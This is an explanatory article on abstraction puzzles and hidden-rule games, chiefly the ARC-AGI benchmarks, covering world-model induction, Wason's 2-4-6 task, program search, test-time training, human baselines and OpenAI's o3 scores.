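# Abstraction puzzles and games with hidden rules as tests of whether AI systems can learn how a new world works

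## Rule induction, world models and two ways of testing them

Abstraction puzzles and games with hidden rules test how well an AI system handles something it has not seen before. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to produce the "after" for one more grid. A typical game has a screen and a few buttons but no instructions, so the player has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The best-known examples are the three ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) benchmarks. They go back to a 2019 proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

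A model that has read much of the internet may do well on law or chemistry exams because it has read something close to the answers. Tests with unfamiliar rules are meant to prevent this, but they succeed only partly. Even when they do, a system can score well without having learned how the new world works.

### A game with one square and two buttons

*Rule induction* means inferring a general rule from a few examples or observations. The *dynamics* of a world are the rules for how it changes, including how it responds to actions. A *world model* is a system's internal representation of these dynamics, which the system can use to predict what an action will do, including in situations it has not yet seen.

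Researchers use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some of these only predict how a scene will continue. A game calls for a model that predicts how the scene responds to an action, which is a function from the current state s and an action a to the next state s′:

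s′ = f(s, a)

When the next state depends partly on chance, the function returns a probability for each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counts any estimate of these probabilities as a world model if its error stays within a fixed bound.

Take a strip of eight cells, numbered 1 to 8, with a square on cell 1 and two buttons, A and B. The state is the number of the cell where the square stands. A player has three candidate rules in mind:

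- Step: A moves the square one cell right, B moves it one cell left.
- Reset: A moves the square one cell right, B sends it back to cell 1.
- Double: A moves the square to the cell with twice the number, B moves it one cell left.

| Press | Step predicts | Reset predicts | Double predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on cell 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B on cell 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A on cell 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B on cell 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

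A player who keeps alternating A and B can't tell the candidates apart, because they all predict that the square will move back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Pressing A twice is better. If the square lands on cell 3, that rules out Double. If B then takes it to cell 2, that rules out Reset too. Step remains, and can be written as f(s, A) = s + 1 and f(s, B) = s − 1. It may still be wrong, because nobody has pressed A on cell 8, where the square might stop, wrap round to cell 1 or end the game.

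Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, call this process of inferring and revising a world model through interaction *world model induction*. They describe it with Bayes' rule:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω) P(Ω)

Here Ω is a candidate world model and e is a new observation. Belief in a candidate after the observation is proportional to the earlier belief times the probability of the observation under that candidate. A player who starts with a belief of one third in each rule still has one third in each after the first press of A. The second press reduces Double to zero and leaves Step and Reset at one half each, and the press of B raises Step to one.

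The three candidate rules were given in advance, though. Infinitely many rules fit any handful of presses (for example, A moves right until the hundredth press and left from then on), and people never consider most of them. Ying and colleagues explain this with levels of knowledge. More abstract knowledge, such as how physical objects behave, makes some specific models, such as a mental map of New York, likely before any evidence comes in. The abstract knowledge still applies in another city, so people don't start from nothing there.

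Designers of hidden-rule tests try to limit the abstract knowledge a player needs to what everybody has. *Core knowledge priors* are basic notions that humans share from early life. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) traces their use in these puzzles to the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) lists the priors for its games as persistent objects, simple geometry (symmetry, inside and outside), simple physics (gravity, bouncing) and agents with goals. It bars letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". In the strip game, the notion of a persistent object lets a player assume that the square on cell 2 is the one that was on cell 1 a moment ago. Under these restrictions, knowing chess or chemistry doesn't help much. I don't think they put people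 and language models on equal terms, however, because people have practised these notions by sight and touch all their lives and a language model often gets the grid as an array of integers.

### Given examples and chosen experiments

In a passive test, such as Chollet's grid puzzles, the test-taker receives the examples. In an active test, the test-taker chooses what to try and sees what happens, as in any game without instructions. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test for language-model agents, makes the same distinction between fixed evidence and probes that the agent constructs itself.

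The difference affects how to interpret a failure. Someone who gets a well-made passive puzzle wrong has made an error of inference. In an active test, a player can reason flawlessly and still fail because the evidence they collected was useless, like the player who alternates A and B.

The classic demonstration comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by writing down their own triples. After each triple he told them whether it fitted, and he asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers increase.

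Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, most often with some version of "goes up by two", and one never announced a rule. One nineteen-year-old tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, heard each time that the numbers fitted, and announced that you add two each time. She had tried only triples that fitted her own rule. The real rule was that the numbers go up, so every triple that fitted hers had to get a yes. After hearing that she was wrong, she announced equal steps in three slightly different wordings before she tried 1 4 9 and found the rule, 17 minutes in.

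Wason calculated the ratio of triples that clashed with a student's stated reasons to triples that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The six had also gathered more evidence, averaging eight triples against fewer than four, so their choice of triples may not fully explain their success.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that the right way to test a guess depends on how it relates to the true rule, so testing cases the guess forbids is not always best. Wason designed his task so that the obvious guesses were narrower than the rule, which meant that only triples outside the guess could expose the mistake. If the guess is "goes up by two" and the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad, and only a triple inside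 it can prove it wrong. For example, 1 3 5 goes up by two but does not fit the rule. When the guess and the rule partly overlap, either kind of test can expose the mistake. Klayman and Ha think that testing cases one expects to fit is often a decent default in real life, where guesses need not be narrower than the truth.

A more general strategy is to choose the experiment on which the surviving candidates disagree most. *Expected information gain* measures this as the average amount by which an experiment will reduce uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an even-odds yes-or-no question. If the three strip rules are equally likely, pressing A on cell 1 has an expected gain of zero, while pressing A on cell 2 has an expected gain of 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the rule. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) applies this measure to agents' experiments in a test where they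 propose scenes to uncover a hidden visual rule.

Language models also tend to choose tests that they expect to confirm their guesses, as the students did. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's task. Models that tried more often to disprove their own guesses tended to find the rule more often, and prompts that encouraged such tests raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used words instead of numbers, so a model might see three vertebrates when the rule was "animals". The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games. About 27% of its tests were confirming ones, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning.

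Newer models have overtaken all of these, so I would not rely on the percentages. The link between choosing good tests and finding the rule is probably more reliable, but other things also matter. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments, switching on a model's reasoning mode raised its success without making it test its guesses any harder. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), a study of causal rules, found that the advantage of active exploration depended on people seeing the outcome of the test they had picked.

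### Task sets and harnesses

What a score can show depends partly on who has seen the tasks. *Public* tasks are open to all. Testers use *semi-private* tasks to evaluate commercial models through their providers' interfaces, so these tasks pass through another company's systems and carry a small risk of leaking. *Private* tasks stay offline and are used only in the competition. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics.

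The other arrangement is the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The basic harness for the hidden-rule games in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) adds each new state to the conversation, takes one action from the model and repeats. A more elaborate harness may supply programming tools, files for notes, or strategies that people wrote after looking at some of the games.

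A special harness can greatly change a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and some of the understanding behind it may come from the people who wrote the harness.

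### Four things a good score can reflect

A system may do well on a hidden-rule test through *recall*, by reproducing what worked on the same task or many like it. As an extreme demonstration, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A subtler sign came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a grid puzzle given as integers, the model named the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those integers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is good evidence that its training included ARC-AGI material, but not that it remembered that puzzle's answer. Secret tasks unlike the public ones separate recall from search, because recall has nothing to draw on there, while search can still succeed with enough attempts.

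*Search without understanding* means trying many things and keeping whatever works. In the strip game, random pressing will eventually put the square on cell 5. The ARC Prize Foundation guards against the crudest form of this search by accepting a level only if random play wins it at most once in 10,000 tries. A tester can tell search from a learned rule by giving the system a second task under the same dynamics and counting its actions. A system that has learned the rule should need fewer exploratory moves than before, whereas one that searches blindly has to start over. The tester must count only actions taken in the game, because a system with a good world model may also search heavily, but internally, before it moves.

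A system may also have *a rule that fits only the cases seen*. A list of the presses made so far and their results is correct about every one of them but useless for predicting cell 6. Systems that make far more impressive predictions can have the same problem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined a model that predicted planetary orbits accurately, and recovered from it a nonsensical law of force, nothing like Newton's. To tell a fitted rule from a world model, a tester can have the system predict, before it acts, the result in a case that differs from the seen cases in a feature they all shared.

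*A world model that also predicts unseen cases* passes that check. Passing is a matter of degree, because a player can be right about cells 2 to 7 and wrong about what happens at the edge.

We can rarely distinguish these four by wins alone. Ying and colleagues, including Chollet, propose testing world model induction with *novel games*, whose rules or goals are hidden or change during play. They want a steady supply of new games because each one stops being novel as players become familiar with it. They concede that success in such games does not directly measure a player's internal world model, and that a large enough system might adapt by generalising patterns without one. So they would also examine how quickly a player learns and how it explores, and ask it about the game's mechanics.

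There is a mathematical argument that success, if broad enough, does require a world model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that its choices alone reveal each transition probability P of its world, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

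for n greater than 1. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and watch which branch it pursues, since a competent agent goes for the likelier one. The error shrinks as the chains of sub-goals get longer, even for an agent that often fails. For an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, the method yields nothing, and the authors prove that no other method could do better.

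In a game without chance, every P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so whether the result applies depends on the proof's premises. The proof assumes a finite, fully visible world with fixed dynamics, where every state is reachable from every other. A game with hidden state or irreversible mistakes violates these assumptions. More importantly, the proof assumes competence across a whole family of goals in the same world, whereas a hidden-rule game usually sets one goal per level, so a win shows competence only at that goal.

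## ARC-AGI-1: static puzzles and their first solvers, 2019 to 2024

ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three ARC-AGI benchmarks, is a collection of 1,000 grid puzzles that grew out of an argument about how to measure intelligence. In 2019 most researchers judged an AI system by its skill at a fixed task, such as a board game or video game. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, so skill alone reveals little about the system's intelligence.

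### Bought skill and the efficiency formula

Developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was useless for anything unlike chess. They can also use training data. Chollet's extreme case is a program with a table of a huge number of game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program plays the move listed for the most similar one in the table. With enough data it can play any video game well, but it has to start from nothing with the next game.

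Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, presumably with abilities that also help in learning other things. But a chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its engineers.

Chollet therefore proposed to measure *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form, his definition is:

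intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × GD / (P + E) ]

He defines the last three terms using the lengths of computer programs. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given t as input. S is the shortest program that solves the task, and K is the system before it has seen the task.

- *Skill* is the average score, on new situations from the task, of whatever strategy the system ends up with. *Value* is a weight for how much the tester cares about the task.
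- *Priors*, P = (H(S) − H(S | K)) / H(S), are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start.
- *Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, again as a share of H(S). Each observation counts by how much it shortens the remaining description of S, so repeats cost a fast learner nothing.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD = H(S | T, K) / H(S), is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the starting system and T, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. (Chollet's prose calls it the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

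The full version also averages over the possible courses of training, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD) with points on a line. In his example, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", and the shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". If a new point at −0.1 is also true, that rule fails, but a longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When the shortest rule for the examples also works on the new cases, GD is zero, and a system earns no credit for solving the task.

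Two systems might reach the same skill on a task whose solution is 100 bits long. Both get 30 relevant bits from the examples, but the first starts with 20 and the second with 60, so P + E is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. At equal GD, the first system would count as 1.8 times as intelligent on this task. The real gap is probably wider, because the second system's built-in knowledge also leaves it less to work out.

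No program can calculate H in general, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't produce scores. An ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Chollet tried to control the formula's other terms by giving every puzzle a new rule and very few examples, and by requiring no knowledge beyond core knowledge priors. The score is a proxy for efficiency only as long as developers can't prepare for the puzzles.

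*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself wanted a definition that researchers could use, and thought that others might be equally valid. He also conceded that nobody had shown that success on his puzzles predicts success at anything else. He acknowledged that his hopes for them might fail, as earlier hopes for chess had, especially if the puzzles could be solved by shortcuts that required no intelligence.

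### A puzzle with three candidate rules

A puzzle typically has three example pairs and one or more test inputs. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to choose the output grid's size and fill in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts per test input, and the later competitions allowed two. The priors resemble those of the ARC-AGI-3 games, plus counting and simple arithmetic on numbers up to about ten.

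Here is a small puzzle in this format, with grids one cell high. G is a grey cell, R is a red cell and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Input | Longest block turns red | Leftmost block turns red | Blocks of two or more turn red | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | `GGG.G..` | `RRR.G..` | `RRR.G..` | `RRR.G..` | `RRR.G..` |
| Pair 2 | `G.GG...` | `G.RR...` | `R.GG...` | `G.RR...` | `G.RR...` |
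| Test | `GG.GGG.` | `GG.RRR.` | `RR.GGG.` | `RR.RRR.` | ? |

After the first pair, a solver might think that either the longest block or the leftmost block turns red. The second pair rules out the leftmost block. Many people would now choose the longest block, but a rule that turns every block of two or more cells red also fits both pairs and gives a different answer on the test. A careful designer would add a third pair to exclude that rule. Chollet allowed repeated attempts partly because a few such ambiguities were likely to remain.

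A correct answer in a passive test like this is evidence of rule induction at most, not of a world model. Chollet listed the static format among the weaknesses of his test. He would have preferred one in which the solver could keep requesting new inputs and was scored on how much feedback it needed before it was reliably right.

### Searching for a program

OpenAI's o3 surpassed the scores of all the early solvers in December 2024, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. The early solvers' methods still matter because they show how many different ways a system can arrive at a correct grid.

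Chollet expected the first successes to come from *program search*. A developer writes a library of basic grid operations, such as "find the blocks", "keep the longest" or "paint it red". The solver combines these operations into candidate programs, runs each on the example inputs, and keeps those that reproduce every example output. It then runs the remaining programs on the test input. In the puzzle above, the search would discard any program that paints the leftmost block after checking the second pair.

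The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three operations and ten billion sequences of five. Brute force can therefore find short programs but not long ones, unless the developer happens to have supplied an operation that performs most of the transformation a puzzle requires.

This method won the first public contest, held on the data-science platform Kaggle in 2020. The contest drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The winner, competing as icecuber, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% that year, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles.

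Afterwards the organisers pooled the 2020 entries and found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one entry, nearly all by some form of brute force. They concluded that a large part of the benchmark was too easy to solve by blind search. A score below about half on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of anything cleverer than search. Icecuber's program also illustrates how developers can increase a program's skill by building in prior knowledge. It solved 39% of the public evaluation puzzles, which its developer had looked at while designing it, and about half that share of the hidden ones.

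Language models made the guesses better informed. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. His system ran them on the examples, asked the model to repair the most promising failures, and took a majority vote among the programs that worked. It solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 9% when asked for the output grid directly. The model could evidently write many of the right programs, but it needed a lot of attempts and a way to tell which programs worked.

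More attempts bring higher scores. Chollet and Knoop's team estimated that a system like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by generating and debugging about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. They argued that a score therefore measures a method and its compute budget together. At comparable budgets, programs written by language models and brute-force search with a hand-written library both scored around 40%, so the team found no decisive advantage for the language models.

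The efficiency formula is little help here because it accounts for information but not computation. Chollet mentioned computational efficiency only as a possible extension, but it has mattered a great deal in practice. When Vahdati and colleagues compared cost with performance, they found that ARC systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

### Training on the puzzle itself

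A language model normally works with frozen weights. The examples go into the prompt, and nothing in the model changes. *Test-time training* instead adjusts the weights separately for each puzzle, just before the model answers it. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the team MindsAI introduced it to ARC in 2023 but kept their 2024 version to themselves. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, published a full recipe. They began with a language model of eight billion parameters that they had already trained on synthetic ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, the procedure has four steps:

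1. Make practice puzzles. The solver doesn't know the test output, but it does know the outputs of the examples. It hides one example's output and treats that example as the test. The two-pair puzzle above yields two practice puzzles, one where the model must predict the second pair from the first and one the other way round.
2. Multiply them by flipping, rotating or recolouring all the grids in a practice puzzle in the same way. In a mirrored copy of the block puzzle the longest block still turns red, and in a recoloured copy it might turn blue. Each copy still has a consistent rule. The researchers capped the practice set at 250 items per puzzle.
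3. Update the weights. A few steps of gradient descent make the correct practice outputs more probable. In the basic version, this means reducing the loss L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | examples, x; θ), where x is the practice input, y its correct output and θ the weights. Only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, changes. Every puzzle gets its own adapter.
4. Vote. The adapted model answers many versions of the real puzzle, some flipped or rotated and some with an example left out. The solver undoes each transformation, keeps the three most frequent answers for each type of transformation, and submits the two most frequent among those.

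This raised accuracy on the 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. In smaller experiments on 80 puzzles with a one-billion-parameter model, the system solved 55% fewer puzzles without the flips, rotations and recolourings. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on single input-output pairs instead of whole practice puzzles.

Much of the improvement therefore comes from the transformed copies, which the researchers added because they knew that a rotated ARC puzzle is nearly always another valid ARC puzzle. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly language and logic tasks without such symmetries, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. This is a much smaller gain than on ARC, although the model also started from a higher level.

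Test-time training dominated the ARC Prize 2024 contest. Entrants had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, to solve 100 private puzzles, or about seven minutes for each. MindsAI scored 55.5% but declined to publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes the winning team's method, which collects every output grid to which the adapted model assigns a high enough probability. It then selects the candidate that the model rates as most probable across rotated and recoloured versions of the puzzle.

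Chollet and his co-organisers took these results as proof that frozen models can't handle new tasks, and wrote that no frozen model had scored above 11% by predicting grids directly. That figure seems too low. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports 18% on the private puzzles for a direct predictor without test-time training. Models that adapted their weights still scored much higher.

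### Stating a rule or predicting the grid

A program-search solver states a rule and then applies it, which Li and colleagues call *induction*. The test-time-training solver predicts the output grid directly from the examples without stating a rule, which they call *transduction*. An induction solver can check its rule against the examples, but it may not find one that passes. Transduction always produces an answer but has no comparable check.

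To compare the two approaches fairly, Li and colleagues trained copies of the same language model on the same synthetic puzzles, some to write Python programs and others to output the answer grid directly. They started with 100 hand-written programs, each of which could solve one training puzzle and generate new inputs for it. A second language model then remixed these programs into about 100,000 new puzzles with solutions.

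The two kinds of model were similarly accurate overall, but each failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. The same division appeared when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, so it was not due to chance. The models that wrote programs did better at counting and at combining several steps, while those that predicted the output directly did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

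The combined system first searches for a program that reproduces all the examples, and predicts the output directly if it finds none. A scaled-up version used up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles, 20,000 candidate programs per puzzle and test-time training. It solved 56.75% of the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 38% for programs alone and 43% for direct prediction alone.

Some of the difference between the two approaches came from imperfect training. Li and colleagues' direct predictor solved only 42% of the puzzles that their program writer solved. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their test-time training to the same predictor, that share rose to 73.5%. Including programs still raised the overall score from 53% to about 62%.

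A rule written as a program is better evidence of rule induction than a correct grid, because anyone can read the program and run it on new inputs. It is still not proof, since about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples in Li and colleagues' experiments gave the wrong test output, as "blocks of two or more" might in the small puzzle above. A correct grid from a direct predictor shows only that the model got one case right. *PotARCin* examines whether a solver that produces the correct output has learned a rule that it can reuse in closely related cases.

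Training on 400,000 practice puzzles also seems to go against the purpose of the test, and Li and colleagues ask whether it is cheating. They answer that the real training data are the 160 hand-written solutions behind the larger dataset, and that the rest is computation. Chollet's formula only partly supports this, because the 160 solutions and the library of functions that came with them contain a great deal of human knowledge about what ARC puzzles are like, which belongs in the denominator. Chollet had also recommended in 2019 that a good test avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, as they could for ARC-AGI-1 by 2024.

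The best systems of 2024 did some rule induction, since they had to infer the private puzzles' rules from a few example pairs. But their developers had prepared them thoroughly for this type of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about Chollet's whole approach, that the benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of abstraction puzzle rather than general intelligence.

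### How well people do

Early claims about human performance were based on very few people. In 2019 Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Two people who took the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary people on a much larger scale, recruiting 1,729 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most received five random puzzles from either the training set or the public evaluation set. After a tutorial, participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each one only whether it was right. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle. If a puzzle had several test inputs, participants had to solve only the first, which made the test slightly easier for them than for machines.

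| | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Public evaluation puzzles | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

A quarter of the participants on the evaluation puzzles left before finishing. The three-attempt average falls to 55.9% if we assume they would have failed every puzzle they skipped, and rises to 68.9% if we assume they would have solved them all. Results also varied widely between people, with a third solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none.

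Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one participant. The corresponding figure for the evaluation set, with two attempts allowed, is 97.8%. This is the share of puzzles that at least one of about ten people solved, so it is more comparable to the 49% for the pooled programs of 2020 than to any one program's score. Other researchers have cited it as the score of the "best human", but no single person achieved it.

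With two attempts, the average crowd-worker scored 60.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, and the best combined system of 2024 scored about 62%. The averages were similar, but when Li and colleagues sorted the puzzles by how hard people found them, their models beat people on the hardest fifth and lost to them on the easiest fifth.

The match also holds only for public puzzles, which developers could study and which the underlying language models may have seen in training. Akyürek and colleagues' submitted system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. Li and colleagues had to shrink their system to run it on the private set, where the smaller version scored 19%, compared with 36.5% on the public set. Some of these drops may reflect harder puzzles, since Chollet and his co-organisers suspected that the sets differ in difficulty for people too. LeGris and colleagues tested only the public puzzles,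 so their 60.2% can't be fairly compared with the ARChitects' 53.5% on the private ones.

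## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 and the jump from test-time compute

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the ARC Prize 2024 contest closed with a best score of 55.5%, OpenAI presented an unreleased model called o3, which the contest's organisers had tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The second score exceeded the 85% required for the grand prize, but o3 was not a contest entry. It ran on OpenAI's machines and cost more to run than the contest allowed.

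### What ARC Prize tested

OpenAI chose the two settings. In one, o3 made six separate attempts, called *samples*, at each puzzle, and in the other it made 1,024. In both settings, it then had to turn the samples into a final answer. In September, ARC Prize had tested some earlier models with a single sample per puzzle (*OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Among them was o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

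| Model | Samples per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| o1-preview | 1 | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| o3 preview | 6 | 1.3 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| o3 preview | 1,024 | 13.8 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The full version of o1, released in early December, scored between 25% and 32% depending on how long it was allowed to reason.

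Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens in the six-sample run and 5.7 billion in the larger one. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run made more attempts rather than longer ones. It took about eleven times as long rather than 172 times, so most of the attempts must have run in parallel. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in the larger run o3 wrote about 137 pages per attempt and 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* (Ord, 2025).

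The cost is harder to determine because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize has revised its estimate twice, each time by applying the price of another OpenAI model to the same token counts.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Six samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| March 2025, at the price of o1-pro | $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
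| December 2025, at the price of o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives the $3,460 figure, and the $30,000 figure is Ord's extrapolation. At the March price, the six-sample run on the semi-private set would have cost about $20,000, twice the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. At the other two prices, it would have cost well under the limit. ARC Prize seems to have missed the cost of the six-sample run on the public puzzles when it last revised its results. It now lists $66,772 for that run, which cost $6,677 according to Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, but 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost $8,880.

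### Long reasoning, many samples and a choice

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to output the answer grid immediately, it can do little computation to work out the rule. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, a long series of reasoning steps that it can refer back to as it continues. On the block puzzle in the previous section, it might write that the leftmost block turns red, find that this fails on the second pair, and then try the longest block. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of reasoning that earned a reward. ARC Prize supposes that the rewards came from automatic checks in mathematics and programming, and from human labels in other areas.

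Models choose each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same puzzle can take a different course. If one attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 6% for six attempts and over 99.99% for 1,024. But ARC-AGI-1 accepts only two answers per test input, so the system also has to pick out the right one. It could take a vote and submit the two most common grids. If 20% of the attempts give the right grid and the rest are scattered among many different wrong ones, more samples make the vote more reliable. But if two of the wrong grids each turn up 30% of the time, more samples make it more likely that both submitted answers will be wrong.

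A second model that scores the attempts could replace the vote. ARC Prize did not know which method o3 used. Chollet, who wrote its report, guessed that an evaluator model guided the search while o3 was still writing its chains of thought, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores possible moves in a board game.

Greenblatt's GPT-4o system of June 2024 openly used the same ingredients, and it checked programs against the example pairs, which filters much better than a vote alone. With about 2,048 programs per puzzle, it scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, where GPT-4o answering directly scored 5%. Both used the same weights, so the whole difference came from sampling, checking, repairs and careful prompts.

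Greenblatt also varied the number of programs and found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling. OpenAI's chart of o1's results on a mathematics competition has the same shape. To compare such returns, one can divide the gain in points by the logarithm of the increase in compute. For o3 this gives

(87.5 − 75.7) / log₁₀(172) ≈ 5.3 points per tenfold increase

or about 1.6 points per doubling. In money, at the latest price, each additional puzzle that the larger run solved cost about $38,000.

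The organisers estimated that Greenblatt's method would need 100 million programs to score 85%, which works out at 9 points per tenfold increase in programs. Vahdati and colleagues fitted a line through the few ARC systems with published costs and found a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase. The smaller gain from o3 does not show that it used compute less well, because it started at 75.7%, with the easy puzzles already solved and only 24 points left to gain. The larger run roughly halved the share of puzzles it failed.

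o3's smaller run is a better comparison with Greenblatt's system. With six samples per puzzle, it scored more than 30 points higher than his system did with 2,048 programs. o3's samples were far longer, totaling about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, but Greenblatt's programs would have matched that total at only 164 tokens each, and a program that solves one of these puzzles is usually longer. His system therefore probably wrote at least as much text as o3 did, and it could also check its programs perfectly against the examples, so a larger number of guesses alone does not explain o3's higher score at this setting.

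### Adaptation or search

Chollet had spent years arguing that language models could not do this, and he called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, an ordinary language model is a store of millions of small programs picked up from human text. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. This can produce any level of skill at familiar tasks, but a new task may need a combination of programs that is not in the store. He thought o3 could build such combinations at test time by searching through chains of thought, each in effect a program written in ordinary language. He added that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these scores.

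He did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence. It failed about 9% of the public puzzles even with 1,024 samples, including some that people find straightforward. He also pointed out that a computer can't test programs written in words by running them on the examples, so another model has to judge them and may do so badly on unfamiliar material. He added that the system depends on chains of thought that human experts have labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned its games by playing against itself.

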